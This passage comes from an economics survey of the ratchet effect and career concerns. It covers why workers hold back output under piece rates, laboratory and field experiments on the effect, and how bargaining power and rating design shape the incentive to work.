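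Because a rate usually applied to everyone doing the same job, one fast worker could harm the rest. Mathewson described a man in a woodworking plant who found he could easily fit more brass plates than his colleagues. They warned him that if the boss noticed, the whole group would have to match his output and the company would cut the rate. Donald Roy's 1952 study of a machine shop also documented workers holding back. Bhaskar (2014) notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that workers in such studies jointly enforced norms of low output and punished people who broke them.

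These accounts are good evidence of why workers held back, but weaker evidence of how much output employers lost, because nobody measured what the same workers would have produced without the threat of a rate cut.

### Can a higher rate at the start solve the problem?

In 1986 Edward Lazear argued that an employer could overcome the ratchet effect by paying a high enough rate at the start. Suppose each extra unit a worker produces this year will cost him 0.5 next year, when the firm adjusts his terms. With δ = 0.9, that loss is worth 0.45 today. If the firm pays him 1 per unit, his net return is 0.55, and with an effort cost of e²/40 he puts in 11 units of effort. If it pays 1.45, his net return is 1 and he puts in the efficient 20. The firm can recover the cost of the higher rate by lowering his fixed salary.

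The steeper rate also makes this year's pay depend more on luck, but Lazear assumed that the worker does not mind risk. Gibbons showed in *Piece-Rate Incentive Schemes* (1987) that Lazear's argument also depends on an unstated assumption. As Bhaskar and Mailath explain, the parties must be able to commit to a long-term contract. Without commitment, the firm cannot get efficient effort from its more productive workers.

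Suppose output is θ + e, where θ is now 60 if the job is easy and 50 if it is hard, and only the worker knows which. The efficient effort is 20, which costs him 10 and produces 80 units on an easy job or 70 on a hard one. If the firm pays 10 for 70 units, a worker with an easy job can produce them with 10 units of effort, at a cost of 2.5. He keeps 7.5, and he can do the same next year because the firm still thinks the job is hard.

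To persuade him to produce 80 units this year, the firm has to cover the cost of his effort and what he gives up in both years:

10 + 7.5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 24.25

A worker with a hard job can also produce 80 units. This takes 30 units of effort and costs him 22.5, so he can collect the 24.25, keep 1.75 and quit. The regulator faced the same "take the money and run" problem. But if the contract bound the worker to stay and produce 80 units again next year for 10, he would lose 12.5 that year and would not accept the contract. The firm could then get efficient effort from both workers.

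Lazear and Gibbons therefore differ over whether the worker will stay until next year, when the firm recovers what it paid him. The workers in Mathewson's book could presumably quit, so Gibbons's assumption suits them better. Lazear's solution is more plausible where leaving is expensive, for instance because the worker would lose a deferred bonus. Laffont and Tirole's theorem about regulated firms implies that the problem gets worse when there are more than two levels of difficulty.

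### When nobody knows how hard the job is

Sometimes neither the firm nor the worker knows how hard a job is, as when the firm has just installed new machines. Firms can time people at work to learn how fast the job can be done, but this helps less if workers get faster with practice. In Bhaskar and Mailath's model, described in the first section, workers can still gain by holding back, because the employer attributes their poor results to the difficulty of the job.

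Suppose a job is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each year the worker succeeds or fails. If he works, his chance of success is 75 percent on an easy job and 50 percent on a hard one. If he shirks, it is 25 percentage points lower on either. Working lowers his utility by 1, and all amounts of money here are measured by their utility to him. The employer sets each year's terms so that, given her own estimate of the difficulty, the job is only just worth taking.

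If the job lasts one year, a bonus of 4 for success is enough to make him work, since working raises his chance of getting it by 25 percentage points. If the job lasts two years, he might shirk in the first while the employer believes that he worked. After a success, she thinks the probability that the job is easy is 60 percent, but he thinks it is 67 percent because he succeeded without trying. After a failure, she thinks it is 33 percent and he thinks it is 40 percent. Either way, his estimate is 6.7 percentage points higher than hers. He therefore expects a better chance of next year's bonus than she assumed when she set the terms, which is worth 0.067 × 0.25 × 4 = 0.067 to him.

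The employer has to raise the first-year bonus from 4 to about 4.27 to stop him shirking that year. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had already argued that incentives must be steeper early on when both sides are learning about a job. They noted that a long-term commitment would help but would be hard for the parties to keep.

A worker who shirks in the first year of a three-year job gains exactly twice as much as he would in a two-year job. Both sides eventually learn how hard the job is, so the difference between their estimates shrinks, and he expects it to fall from 6.7 to 6.3 points by the third year. But the employer has to pay a larger bonus in the second year to prevent shirking then, which makes the worker's advantage more valuable. He gains 0.071 in the second year and 0.063 in the third, for a total of 0.133.

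If he does not discount the future, each further year adds the same amount. The table shows the effect on the first year's bonus.

| Length of the job in years | Gain from shirking in year 1 | Bonus needed in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 31 | 2.00 | 12.0 |

In the first year of a 16-year job, shirking brings later gains worth as much as the cost of working, so the bonus has to be twice as large as in a one-year job. Bhaskar and Mailath prove that the gain from shirking grows at least in proportion to the years remaining, under a condition on how results depend on effort and difficulty that always holds when only two results are possible. They also assume that the worker's pay elsewhere depends little on how hard this job turns out to be. In a related example, without the increases in later bonuses, the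 gain would stay below a fixed limit however long the job lasted.

The worker dislikes risk, and the cost of risk rises roughly with the square of the bonus. Bhaskar and Mailath show that the employer's expected wage bill also grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship, and much faster for some workers. If the relationship is long enough, the employer does better to let the worker shirk in at least some years.

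This conclusion depends on the worker being patient. If he values next year's pay at 90 percent of this year's, his gain from shirking in the example levels off at 0.6 and the bonus levels off at 6.4. An employer who benefits greatly from effort might be willing to pay that bonus indefinitely.

It is also hard to predict when the employer will ask for effort. A worker who shirks this year profits from his better estimate only in later years when he can earn a bonus, so he is cheaper to motivate this year if the employer plans to pay a flat wage next year. Bhaskar and Mailath worked through an example with a series of employers, each concerned only with her own period. When the chance of an easy job was 65 percent, the first employer asked for effort if the relationship lasted one, two or four periods, but not three or five.

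Steep early bonuses create another problem when a worker can choose exactly how hard to work. Bhaskar found that a bonus large enough to stop him from doing slightly less than the employer wants also leads him to do slightly more. He earns more this year by overworking, and he can quit if the employer then decides that the job is easy and sets harsh terms. In the earlier example, a worker on a rate of 1.45 who expects to quit puts in 29 units of effort instead of 20. No bonus can therefore get him to choose a moderate level of effort in the first year. The problem disappears if both sides can commit to a two-year contract, or if the employer is unsure how good the worker's alternatives are. We should therefore not expect real workers to choose such extreme levels of effort.

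### Offers from other employers

In most of these models, a worker who leaves his employer ends up equally well off whatever his talent, which makes sense if the alternative is unemployment. But an able worker can usually take his ability to another firm, and Kanemoto and MacLeod showed in *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (1992) that this can protect him from the ratchet effect.

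The other firm does not need to know that he is talented. Suppose it lets anyone use its equipment for a fee of 30 and keep the value of what they produce. After the fee and the burden of the work, an ordinary worker would make 20 and a talented one 70. If his present employer discovered his talent and raised his fee to 66, he would make only 34 by staying, so he would leave. An employer who expects this will not raise the fee, so the worker has no reason to hide his talent.

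Charness and colleagues point out that this argument does not cover the case Gibbons studied, where the worker knows something about the firm's technology that the firm does not. A worker who knows that his job is easy cannot take that job with him when he leaves. For this case, Ickes and Samuelson proposed in 1987 that an employer commit in advance to moving workers between jobs. A worker then has less reason to make his job look hard, because the next person to hold it will benefit from the easier terms.

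### Competition in a laboratory labour market

Charness and colleagues tested the effect of competition with 159 students in France. Some played firms that each owned a food stand, and others played talented workers who could rent one. A computer made the decisions for low-talent workers, who made up two thirds of all workers. A worker paid the firm a fixed fee and kept the income from the stand, which amounts to a piece rate of 100 percent with a charge for taking part.

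Each round had two stages. In the first, which represented one week, every firm charged a fee of 15. A talented worker earned 35 by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing a little. The firm saw how much he produced but not whether he was talented. In the second stage, which represented two weeks, the firm could charge either 30 or 66. A talented worker who produced a lot in that stage earned 70 at the low fee and 34 at the high one. A worker with low talent would refuse the high fee and leave the firm with nothing.

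A talented worker earned 35 + 34 = 69 if he revealed his talent in the first stage and his firm then charged the high fee. If he held back in the first stage and his firm charged the low fee, he earned 22.5 + 70 = 92.5. A firm that learned nothing from the first stage did best to charge the low fee, because the high fee was worth the risk only if the chance that its worker was talented exceeded 45 percent.

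The experiment compared three markets, with three sessions in each. In the first, each worker dealt with the same firm in both stages. In the second, each worker could choose between two firms in each stage, and the firm he had not worked for did not know what he had produced. In the third, each firm could choose between two workers, and if one refused its offer, the other received the same offer. Everyone played five rounds with only the first stage, then 20 rounds with both stages and new partners each time.

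| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talented workers who held back in the first stage | 61% | 0% | 12% |
| Firms charging the high fee after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms charging the high fee after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Average earnings of talented workers | 80 | 104 | 44 |
| Average earnings of firms | 47 | 23 | 51 |

Without competition, talented workers held back 61 percent of the time. The same people had produced a lot in 93 percent of the one-stage rounds, so they understood the task and held back because of what the firm might do next. Given how often firms charged each fee, a talented worker could expect to earn about 88 by holding back and 72 by revealing his talent. Four of the 14 talented workers still produced a lot every time.

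When two firms competed for each worker, no worker held back output in any of the 180 cases. Some firms still asked workers who had produced a lot for the high fee, but these workers had at least one offer at the low fee 97 percent of the time. Nearly all the workers whose own firm asked for the high fee moved to the other firm.

Holding back was also rare when workers competed for jobs. This is more surprising, because firms charged almost every productive worker the high fee. Charness and colleagues explain that a firm risks less by charging the high fee when it has two workers to choose from, because if one refuses, the other may accept. The firm will therefore charge the high fee if it thinks the chance that its present worker is talented is at least about 30 percent, compared with 45 percent when it has only one worker. If every talented worker held back, that chance would be one in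 three, so firms would still charge the high fee and workers would gain nothing by holding back. A worker who held back might also lose his place to the other worker before he could benefit.

Firms replaced only 37 percent of the workers who had produced little, although theory predicted that they would offer the job to the other worker first. They also charged the high fee more often than predicted. Given these choices, a talented worker would earn an estimated 62 by holding back and 69 by producing a lot. The difference is modest, but 12 of the 16 talented workers never held back.

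Competition therefore raised output whichever side it favoured, but it had opposite effects on workers' pay. Talented workers kept most of what they produced when firms competed for them, but firms kept most of it when workers competed for jobs. Earnings fell to 44 partly because there was only one job for every two workers.

The experiment used the same two fees in every market, but in a real market competition would probably change them. Charness and colleagues think this would strengthen their result, because workers would gain even less by hiding their talent. Their result also fits the evidence from the Chilean drinks company, where salespeople had few other employers to move to and held back a good deal of output.

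### Learning to hold back

Earlier experiments had found less holding back. In a 1998 experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most workers revealed how productive they were, even when an employer could use the information against them. The employers often did not use it, so the workers had little reason to hide their productivity.

In *Gaming against Managers in Incentive Systems*, Cooper, Kagel, Lo and Gu (1999) recruited Chinese students and managers of Chinese firms, told them they were playing central planners and factory managers, and offered them payments that were large compared with their incomes. Participants playing managers of productive factories often kept their first-period output low to avoid a harder target, but they took time to learn this.

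Charness and colleagues think their participants learned more quickly because the game was simpler. Talented workers without competition still held back more often as the rounds went on, with most of the increase in the first ten. A new employee may likewise need to see a few rate cuts, or hear about them from colleagues, before he starts to hold back.

### Filling envelopes alone and in groups

In these games people chose their output from a list. Cardella and Depew instead gave students at Texas Tech University a real task, filling envelopes with letters asking for donations to the university's alumni association. The students worked for two ten-minute periods, with a break in between, and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first.

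Cardella and Depew paid one group 20 cents per envelope in both periods, regardless of first-period output, to find out how much people could produce without a reason to hold back. They told another group that anyone who filled more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second. About three quarters of the students would probably have exceeded that limit if they had worked normally.

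Someone who could fill 35 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would earn $11.50 by working normally and $14.80 by stopping at 29. Even the fastest student in the first group, who filled 54 envelopes, would have earned more by stopping at 29.

Other students worked in groups of seven. If at least four exceeded 29 envelopes, everyone's rate fell to 10 cents. Some groups worked without talking, while others had three minutes beforehand to talk in private.

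| | Average envelopes in the first period | Share who filled 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of a rate cut | 34.6 | 24% |
| Cut based on own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| Cut based on the group, no talking | 33.5 | 29% |
| Cut based on the group, after talking | 31.7 | 53% |

When the cut depended on each person's own output, average output fell by 15 percent, and 36 percent of the students stopped at exactly 28 or 29 envelopes. Only 2 percent of those who faced no threat of a cut stopped there. This is strong evidence that the students held back on purpose, since fatigue or lack of interest would not lead so many to stop just short of the limit.

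In the groups that could not talk, output was almost the same as without the threat. Everyone in a group would benefit if four members held back, but each would prefer to leave it to the others. Talking helped groups cooperate, even though nobody could see how much the others produced or punish anyone who broke an agreement. Factory workers can often do both, so they may find it easier to hold back together. The rule also made cooperation fairly easy, because only four members had to hold back. Cardella and Depew think that groups would find it harder to coordinate if the cut depended on their total output.

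The students who had held back in the first period also produced less in the second, when they no longer had a reason to hold back. Those who had faced an individual cut averaged 39.8 envelopes, compared with 44.6 for those who had faced no threat. The cut had reduced some students' rate to 10 cents, which might have discouraged them. To check this, Cardella and Depew had another group work without a threat in the first period and then for 10 cents in the second. That group averaged 43.6, so the lower rate explains little of the difference.

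Cardella and Depew conclude that people who held back lost practice, which reduced their later output by at least 9 percent. Those who worked at full speed had more time to find quicker methods, such as filling a whole stack of envelopes before sealing any. Some who held back may instead have got used to a slower pace. Either way, the ratchet effect can reduce an employer's output even after the threat of a rate cut has gone.

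In this experiment the limit was public and the cut was automatic. The results therefore show how people respond when they are sure that high output will reduce their pay, but not how often employers would make such a cut. Charness and colleagues provide better evidence on that, because in their experiment other students set the fees and nearly always raised them when they could.

### Tree planters and rate cuts

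Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran an experiment at a tree-planting firm that pays piece rates. In a trial period, the workers knew that the firm might later raise their rate if they planted few enough trees. Cardella and Depew report that the workers planted fewer trees during the trial than in a control period. This is evidence that people hold back in a real job as well as in a laboratory, but the chance of a raise differs from the threat that the tire workers described.

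Shearer's experiment in *Piece-rate cuts and ratchet effects* (2022) came closer to that threat. The firm first paid planters a rate well above its usual one and told them it might cut the rate. It later did, but kept the rate above the usual level. The planters could lose part of a temporary gain, whereas Mathewson's workers feared having to work harder for the same pay indefinitely.

Farm leases provide some evidence against the ratchet effect. In 1999 Allen and Lueck looked for signs that landowners set harder terms after a tenant had done well. They found only limited evidence of this in leases where the tenant pays the landowner a share of the crop, and concluded that the ratchet effect could not explain which kind of lease people chose. Cardella and Depew caution that the study assumed landowners' choice between new and existing tenants was unrelated to the tenants' productivity. If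 landowners keep their best tenants, a comparison of old and new leases could miss a ratchet effect. Landowners may also avoid harsh terms because a good tenant can rent from someone else.

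## Both effects in one model: who gains from what performance reveals

The manager in Holmström's model tries to look capable, while a regulated firm may try to look inefficient. Laffont and Tirole named three differences between the two models: who knows the agent's ability, whether a contract can reward results, and whether outside offers depend on those results.

One of their examples suggests which of these differences reverses the incentive. Dealers who lease petrol stations face much higher rents once they succeed. A dealer keeps his takings after paying the rent, so he has a strong direct incentive to sell more, but doing so also raises his later rent. If rival oil companies would bid for a dealer with a good record, he would have less reason to fear that a good year would lead to a higher rent.

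Meyer and Vickers (1997) put both effects into one model in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*. Nobody in the model knows the agent's ability, so Meyer and Vickers could vary the rewards and outside offers without changing what people know.

### One formula for both incentives

An agent works for two years, and his output each year is θ + e + ε. Each year he receives a fixed payment plus a direct reward for each unit of output, d₁ in year 1 and d₂ in year 2. His bargaining share, b, is the fraction of any rise in his estimated ability that he receives in later pay. It is one if employers compete for him and zero if a single principal can hold him to terms he will only just accept.

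Suppose year 1's results raise the estimate of his ability by one unit. Everyone now expects him to produce one more unit in year 2, so his direct reward should rise by d₂. His total pay should rise by b, so his fixed payment has to change by b − d₂.

An extra unit of effort in year 1 earns him d₁ immediately and raises the estimate by τ on average. His fixed payment in year 2 therefore changes by (b − d₂)τ. His direct reward in year 2 doesn't rise, because the extra effort has not made him any abler. Without discounting, he works until

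c′(e₁) = d₁ + (b − d₂)τ

The term bτ is the career concern, and −d₂τ is the ratchet effect. The career concern is stronger if b is greater than d₂, and the ratchet effect is stronger if b is less than d₂.

Holmström's manager has no direct reward and receives the full value of his reputation, so his return to effort is τ. Meyer and Vickers's regulated firm keeps everything it saves until the next price review, when the regulator passes the expected savings on to customers. Both of its direct rewards are one and its bargaining share is zero, so its return to effort is 1 − τ. The table shows the implicit incentive in these and other cases when τ is 0.5.

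| Agent | Bargaining share (b) | Direct reward in year 2 (d₂) | Implicit incentive in year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager on a salary, with competing employers | 1 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Manager with a bonus, with competing employers | 1 | 0.571 | +0.21 |
| Employee on a salary, with no other offers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulated firm, or dealer with no other offers | 0 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Dealer with competing offers | 1 | 1 | 0 |

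An agent holds back when his later reward depends on output and he receives too little of what his reputation is worth. Both conditions are necessary. The salaried employee without other offers gains nothing by looking able, but he also loses nothing, so he has no reason to hold back. The dealer with competing offers has no reason to hold back either, even though his direct reward is large. Because he also keeps the full value of what he sells in year 1, his effort is efficient.

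Hidden information is not necessary for either effect, and it does not determine which one prevails. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, talented workers knew they were talented. They usually held back when they could deal with only one firm, but competition between firms nearly eliminated this behavior. Hidden information does make the ratchet effect harder to correct. A regulator cannot simply offer a larger reward for low costs at the start, because a high-cost firm may collect the reward and then leave.

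The bargaining share depends partly on what the results reveal. If a petrol station sells a lot because its dealer is good with customers, he can take that skill to a rival company, but he can't do the same if the sales come from being on a busy road. Laffont and Tirole also mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive. Their behaviour makes sense if they expected their own employer to respond to high output but did not expect other employers to bid for them.

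### Why bargaining power changes the bonus but not effort

Now suppose that the agent dislikes risk and that he and the principal choose each year's bonus rate at the start of that year. When b is one, this is Gibbons and Murphy's model. Meyer and Vickers found that changing b alters the first bonus but has no effect on effort in either year or on the joint gain.

To see why, consider what happens when the agent's output in year 1 is one unit higher than expected. He earns d₁ immediately, and his expected pay in year 2 rises by bτ. His total exposure to the result is therefore

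A = d₁ + bτ

If the extra unit came from effort rather than ability or luck, he gains only A − d₂τ. The principal has lowered his fixed payment because she expects him to earn a larger bonus in year 2, but his extra effort won't bring him one.

The risk he bears in year 1 and his effort depend on A, but not on how A is divided between d₁ and bτ. The bonus in year 2 doesn't depend on b, because the two sides can divide that year's gain through the fixed payment. So if b rises, they can reduce d₁ by the increase in bτ, which leaves A unchanged, and adjust the fixed payment in year 1 to offset any change in how they share the later gain.

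In the running example, ability and luck each have a variance of 100, effort costs e²/40, and the agent's dislike of risk, r, is 0.1. The cost of risk relative to effort is then R = r(V₁ + σ²)c″ = 1, and the best bonus in year 2 is 0.571, as before. In year 1, a little more exposure increases effort, which is worth 1 − (A − d₂τ) per unit after its cost, but it also increases risk. The two balance when

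1 − (A − d₂τ) = RA

A = (1 + d₂τ)/(1 + R) = (1 + 0.286)/2 = 0.643

The return to effort is 0.643 − 0.286 = 0.357 in year 1 and 0.571 in year 2. Multiplying each return by the efficient effort of 20 gives the agent's effort, about 7.1 units in year 1 and 11.4 in year 2. His bargaining share, b, doesn't affect these levels and changes only the first bonus, d₁ = 0.643 − 0.5b.

| Bargaining share (b) | Bonus in year 1 | Implicit incentive | Return to effort in year 1 | Bonus in year 2 |
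|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.643 | −0.286 | 0.357 | 0.571 |
| 0.25 | 0.518 | −0.161 | 0.357 | 0.571 |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | −0.036 | 0.357 | 0.571 |
| 0.75 | 0.268 | 0.089 | 0.357 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.357 | 0.571 |

This reconciles two predictions that seemed to conflict. Gibbons and Murphy predicted that bonuses would rise over a career, and their evidence on chief executives supports this prediction. Lazear, and Milgrom and Roberts, argued that incentives should be strongest at the start of a job. In Gibbons and Murphy's model, employers compete for the manager, so his reputation already motivates him and his first bonus can be small. An agent without other offers needs a larger first bonus to offset the ratchet effect.

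In the example, the bonus rises over time when the agent's bargaining share, b, is above 0.143, but the career concern outweighs the ratchet effect only when b is above 0.571. When b is 0.4, the bonus rises from 0.443 to 0.571, even though the agent would on balance lose later pay by looking able. A rising bonus is therefore weak evidence that career concerns are stronger than the ratchet effect. It may rise only because people are less certain about the agent's ability at the start, which makes an early bonus riskier.

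The ratchet term reduces the joint gain because it weakens the agent's reason to work without reducing the risk he bears. A good result in year 1 lowers his fixed payment in year 2, and a larger bonus offsets this only if the result came from ability rather than effort. Without the ratchet term, the best exposure in year 1 would be 0.5, effort would be 10 units, and the joint gain that year would be 5. With it, effort is 7.1 units and the gain is 1.7.

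Long-term contracts recover little of this loss in the example. If both sides could commit to terms for both years, they would choose a bonus of 0.4 each year. Their total gain would be 8.0, compared with 7.4 under one-year contracts. The agent would still face the risk of being less able than expected, which would lower his results in both years.

Bargaining power does matter when the parties cannot adjust the bonus. An official on a fixed salary has a return to effort of bτ, which is 0.5 if other employers compete for him and zero if none do. The result also requires an agent with no bargaining power to stay for the second year. If he can leave without loss, he can collect the bonus of 0.643 on extra effort and quit before the ratchet effect reduces his pay. He would then exert nearly 13 units of effort instead of 7. Bhaskar identified this problem in piece-rate work.

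### When better information helps and when it hurts

With fixed rewards, better information about output has opposite effects on the effort of Holmström's manager and the regulated firm. If the variance of luck falls from 100 to 25, the signal weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Employers and the regulator then both respond more to results, which raises the manager's effort from 10 to 16 and lowers the firm's from 10 to 4.

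Yildirim describes Meyer and Vickers as showing that comparing an agent with a peer strengthens or weakens the agent's incentives, depending on whether the two mainly share luck or ability.

Suppose two sales managers work in neighbouring towns, and their luck has a correlation of 0.8 because the same weather and local economy affect both. Their abilities are unrelated. If the neighbour does badly, conditions were probably bad, so a given result from the first manager is more impressive. The best estimate of the first manager's ability puts a weight of 0.595 on his own output and −0.238 on his neighbour's. The weight on his own output is higher than the 0.5 it would have without the comparison, because the comparison removes some of the luck.

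Suppose instead that their luck is unrelated but their abilities have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because the same person selected and trained them. The neighbour's success is then evidence that the first manager is able too. The weights become 0.405 on his own output and 0.238 on his neighbour's. Because employers learn about him from his neighbour's output, they learn less from his own.

| Comparison | Weight on own output | Weight on peer's output | Effort of a manager paid through reputation | Effort of a regulated firm |
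|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | – | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Peer shares most of the luck | 0.595 | −0.238 | 11.9 | 8.1 |
| Peer shares most of the ability | 0.405 | 0.238 | 8.1 | 11.9 |

For the regulated firm, "ability" means lasting efficiency. A regulator who compares two electricity companies with similar equipment relies less on each company's own costs, so each keeps more of what it saves. If she compares companies that face the same storms but have different equipment, she learns more about each one, and each keeps less. In this symmetric example, the comparison has no effect on effort if luck is as strongly correlated between the companies as ability is.

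The ratchet effect can make comparing the agent with a peer harmful even when the principal is free to choose the best bonuses. In a one-year job, comparison with a peer who shares either most of the agent's ability or most of his luck reduces the agent's risk and raises the joint gain in the running example from 5.0 to 5.4. In a two-year job, comparison with the peer who shares most of his ability raises the total gain from 7.4 to 9.2, but comparison with the peer who shares most of his luck lowers it to 6.1.

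This happens because removing luck from year 2's results makes a larger bonus worthwhile that year, and the principal learns more about ability from year 1's results. Both changes strengthen the ratchet effect, which rises from 0.29 to 0.58 per unit of effort. The agent works harder in year 2, but his effort in year 1 falls to 5.5 units. The principal would do better if she could promise at the start to make less use of the comparison.

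### Choosing what employers see

In the models so far, employers see all the evidence about a worker's ability. A hospital authority or school board can instead publish a rating and withhold the underlying results. In *Motivational Ratings*, Hörner and Lambert (2021) asked which rating would make a worker with career concerns work hardest.

Revealing more about a worker's performance can reduce effort. In one of Hörner and Lambert's examples, the rater sees two measures, one that depends on effort and luck and another that depends on ability and luck. If she publishes them separately, employers set pay using only the measure of ability, so the worker has no reason to make an effort. If she publishes only their sum, employers cannot tell effort from ability, so effort raises the worker's pay.

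Suppose luck has a variance of 100 in each measure, ability has a variance of 300, and effort costs e²/40 as before. Without discounting, publishing the sum of the two measures leads to 12 units of effort. The best rating puts two thirds of the weight on the measure of effort and one third on the measure of ability, which raises effort to 15. Putting more weight on the measure of effort would not help, because employers would then learn too little about ability to base pay on the rating.

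A rater who sees only output can mix results from different years. Consider a three-year career in which ability has a variance of 800, luck has a variance of 100, and the worker values next year's pay at half of this year's. The rater publishes year 1's output before year 2. Before year 3, she publishes a new rating, and year 3's employers cannot see the old one. Her best choice for the new rating is

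1.55 × output in year 2 − 0.55 × output in year 1

An extra unit produced in year 2 then raises pay in year 3 by 1.16, compared with 0.47 if employers could see both years' output. An extra unit in year 1 lowers pay in year 3 by 0.41. The worker still has a reason to work in year 1, because higher output raises his pay in year 2. His effort falls from 11.2 to 6.8 units in year 1 but rises from 4.7 to 11.6 in year 2.

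The rater may hold an old success against a worker, as in the ratchet effect, but does so here to increase total effort. Both years' outputs reflect the same ability, so subtracting some of the first from the second leaves a rating that responds more to recent effort. Hörner and Lambert note that firms often judge managers against the previous year's results even when the firms have committed to a pay formula, which the ratchet effect cannot easily explain. In the three-year example, the best rating puts a negative weight on the first year's output only when ability varies widely or the worker is very impatient. At a discount factor of 0.9, the variance of ability would have to be more than 19 times that of luck.

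For a long career in which ability changes, Hörner and Lambert found that the best rating gives a result from t periods ago a weight proportional to

e^(−κt) + [√r(1 − √r)/(κ − √r)]e^(−rt)

In this formula, κ is how fast a result loses its value as evidence of current ability, and r is the worker's discount rate. Both are measured relative to the speed at which ability returns to its average. The first term is what an honest estimate of ability would use, and the second is added only to motivate the worker. If κ is 2 and r is 1/9, a result from three periods ago retains about 9 percent of its original weight, compared with 0.2 percent in an honest estimate. A patient worker cares about the distant future, so he has more reason to work when his results affect his rating for longer.

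This works only if employers cannot look up old ratings, which would let them separate recent results from earlier ones. If old ratings stay visible and output is the rater's only information, she can do no better than publish her honest estimate. When r is 1/9, the return to effort is then 25 percent lower than under the best confidential rating. But employers' estimates vary 25 percent more from worker to worker, which in this model means employers are better informed.

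Feedback to the worker can create a ratchet effect within a career-concerns model. Hansen (2013), in *Performance Feedback with Career Concerns*, found that a worker who learns his results partway through a job can use his effort now to influence what his employer believes about his later effort. In Hansen's model, the best policy is to tell the worker about middling results but not very good or very bad ones.

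### Ratings that use other people's results

Yildirim extended the question to an organisation that rates several people whose talents are related. Under confidential ratings, the employers interested in each person see only that person's rating. Under public ratings, every employer sees everyone's. (Hörner and Lambert use "public" to mean that one worker's past ratings stay visible.)

We have seen that effort falls from 10 units to 8.1 when employers can also see the output of a peer with similar ability. The organisation can avoid this by showing each person's employers only that person's own output. It can often do even better by including the peer's output in the rating in a way employers cannot undo.

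In Yildirim's model with normal distributions, the best confidential rating of a worker is the average of two quantities, scaled to have equal variance. The first is the estimate of the worker's ability that employers would make if they saw everyone's output. The second measures how strongly everyone's output indicates extra effort by the worker. A peer's success raises the estimate of the worker's ability, but it also makes it more likely that the worker's own success came from talent rather than effort. The worker's rating may therefore rise or fall when a peer succeeds.

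The table shows the return to effort for two people whose abilities have a correlation of 0.8 and whose luck is unrelated. The efficient return is 1.

| Variance of luck relative to ability | Employers see both outputs | Employers see own output only | Best confidential rating | Effect of one more unit of peer's output, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.179 | 0.200 | 0.210 | +0.22 |
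| 1 | 0.405 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.800 | 0.862 | −0.27 |

When individual results are noisy, the best rating gives a worker credit for peers' success, because employers need the extra evidence of talent before they will respond to the rating. It marks the worker down for peers' success if individual results are already reliable, and shared luck also shifts it in that direction.

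These results could affect whom an organisation hires. If employers see everyone's output, people with unrelated talents work harder than people with similar talents, because each person's results reveal more about that person. With the best confidential ratings, similar talents help the organisation or at least do no harm.

Employers seem to judge people partly by their peers. Yildirim cites a study of Colombian graduates by MacLeod and colleagues, who found that employers paid more to people from colleges with high average admission scores. After Colombia introduced an exit exam for graduates, the college's reputation counted for less and individual scores counted for more. These findings are evidence of how employers learn, but they don't show how hard students work.

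In Yildirim's model, the organisation prefers confidential ratings, while the people it rates prefer public ones. If everyone finds effort about equally costly, the best public rating reveals all the results. When ability and luck have equal variances, people then exert 8.1 units of effort, compared with 10 under confidential ratings. Employers' estimates are right on average, so people expect the same later pay under either system, but public ratings reduce their cost of effort by about 0.9.

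This disagreement depends on first-year pay being fixed, which lets the organisation keep the benefit of extra effort. If employers competed for these people at the start, as they do for Holmström's manager, first-year pay would reflect the effort employers expected. Each person would gain 7.5 from effort under confidential ratings and about 6.5 under public ones, and so would prefer confidentiality too.

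Yildirim thinks the disagreement fits the fact that about 60 percent of American private-sector workers say their employer bans or discourages talk about pay, while regulators increasingly require openness. But employers may also want secrecy to gain an advantage in pay negotiations, and the survey figure doesn't separate that motive from a wish to strengthen career concerns.

When effort costs differ widely, even the best public rating may leave out some information. In one of Yildirim's examples, one of three people responds to incentives nine times as strongly as the other two. If the correlation between their talents is 0.6, the best rating reveals a score based almost entirely on the most responsive person's output, along with the difference between the other two people's outputs. Withholding the rest stops employers from using the other two's results to judge the most responsive person.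 This raises total effort by about 4 percent compared with revealing everything, but the other two work less.

### Scores that set prices

The design of a score also matters when the person it describes wants to look less valuable. Firms can use a customer's past purchases to estimate how much she is willing to pay, and charge her accordingly. Bonatti and Cisternas (2019), in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, studied customers who buy less now to keep down their scores and therefore their future prices. In Meyer and Vickers's model, such a customer would have a bargaining share of zero, since the firms gain when she looks keen to buy.

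Firms in this model prefer a score that gives past purchases more weight than an accurate estimate would. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, such a score is less closely related to what a customer will pay now, so prices react less to it at first. The customer then has less reason to hide demand, and firms can learn more from each purchase. A patient worker's best career rating also gives the past extra weight, but it does so to let good work raise his pay for longer.

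Secrecy can hurt customers in a way it did not hurt the rated workers, because the firms hide the score from the customer herself. She can then infer it only from the prices she sees, and she takes a high price as a sign that firms think she will pay a lot. Bonatti and Cisternas found that hidden scores make customers less sensitive to prices, which leads firms to charge more on average. Customers can end up worse off than if they had naively ignored the effect of their purchases on later prices. When customers can see their scores, those whose average willingness to pay is high benefit from the data collection, because they gain more from lower average prices than they lose when firms charge different people different prices.
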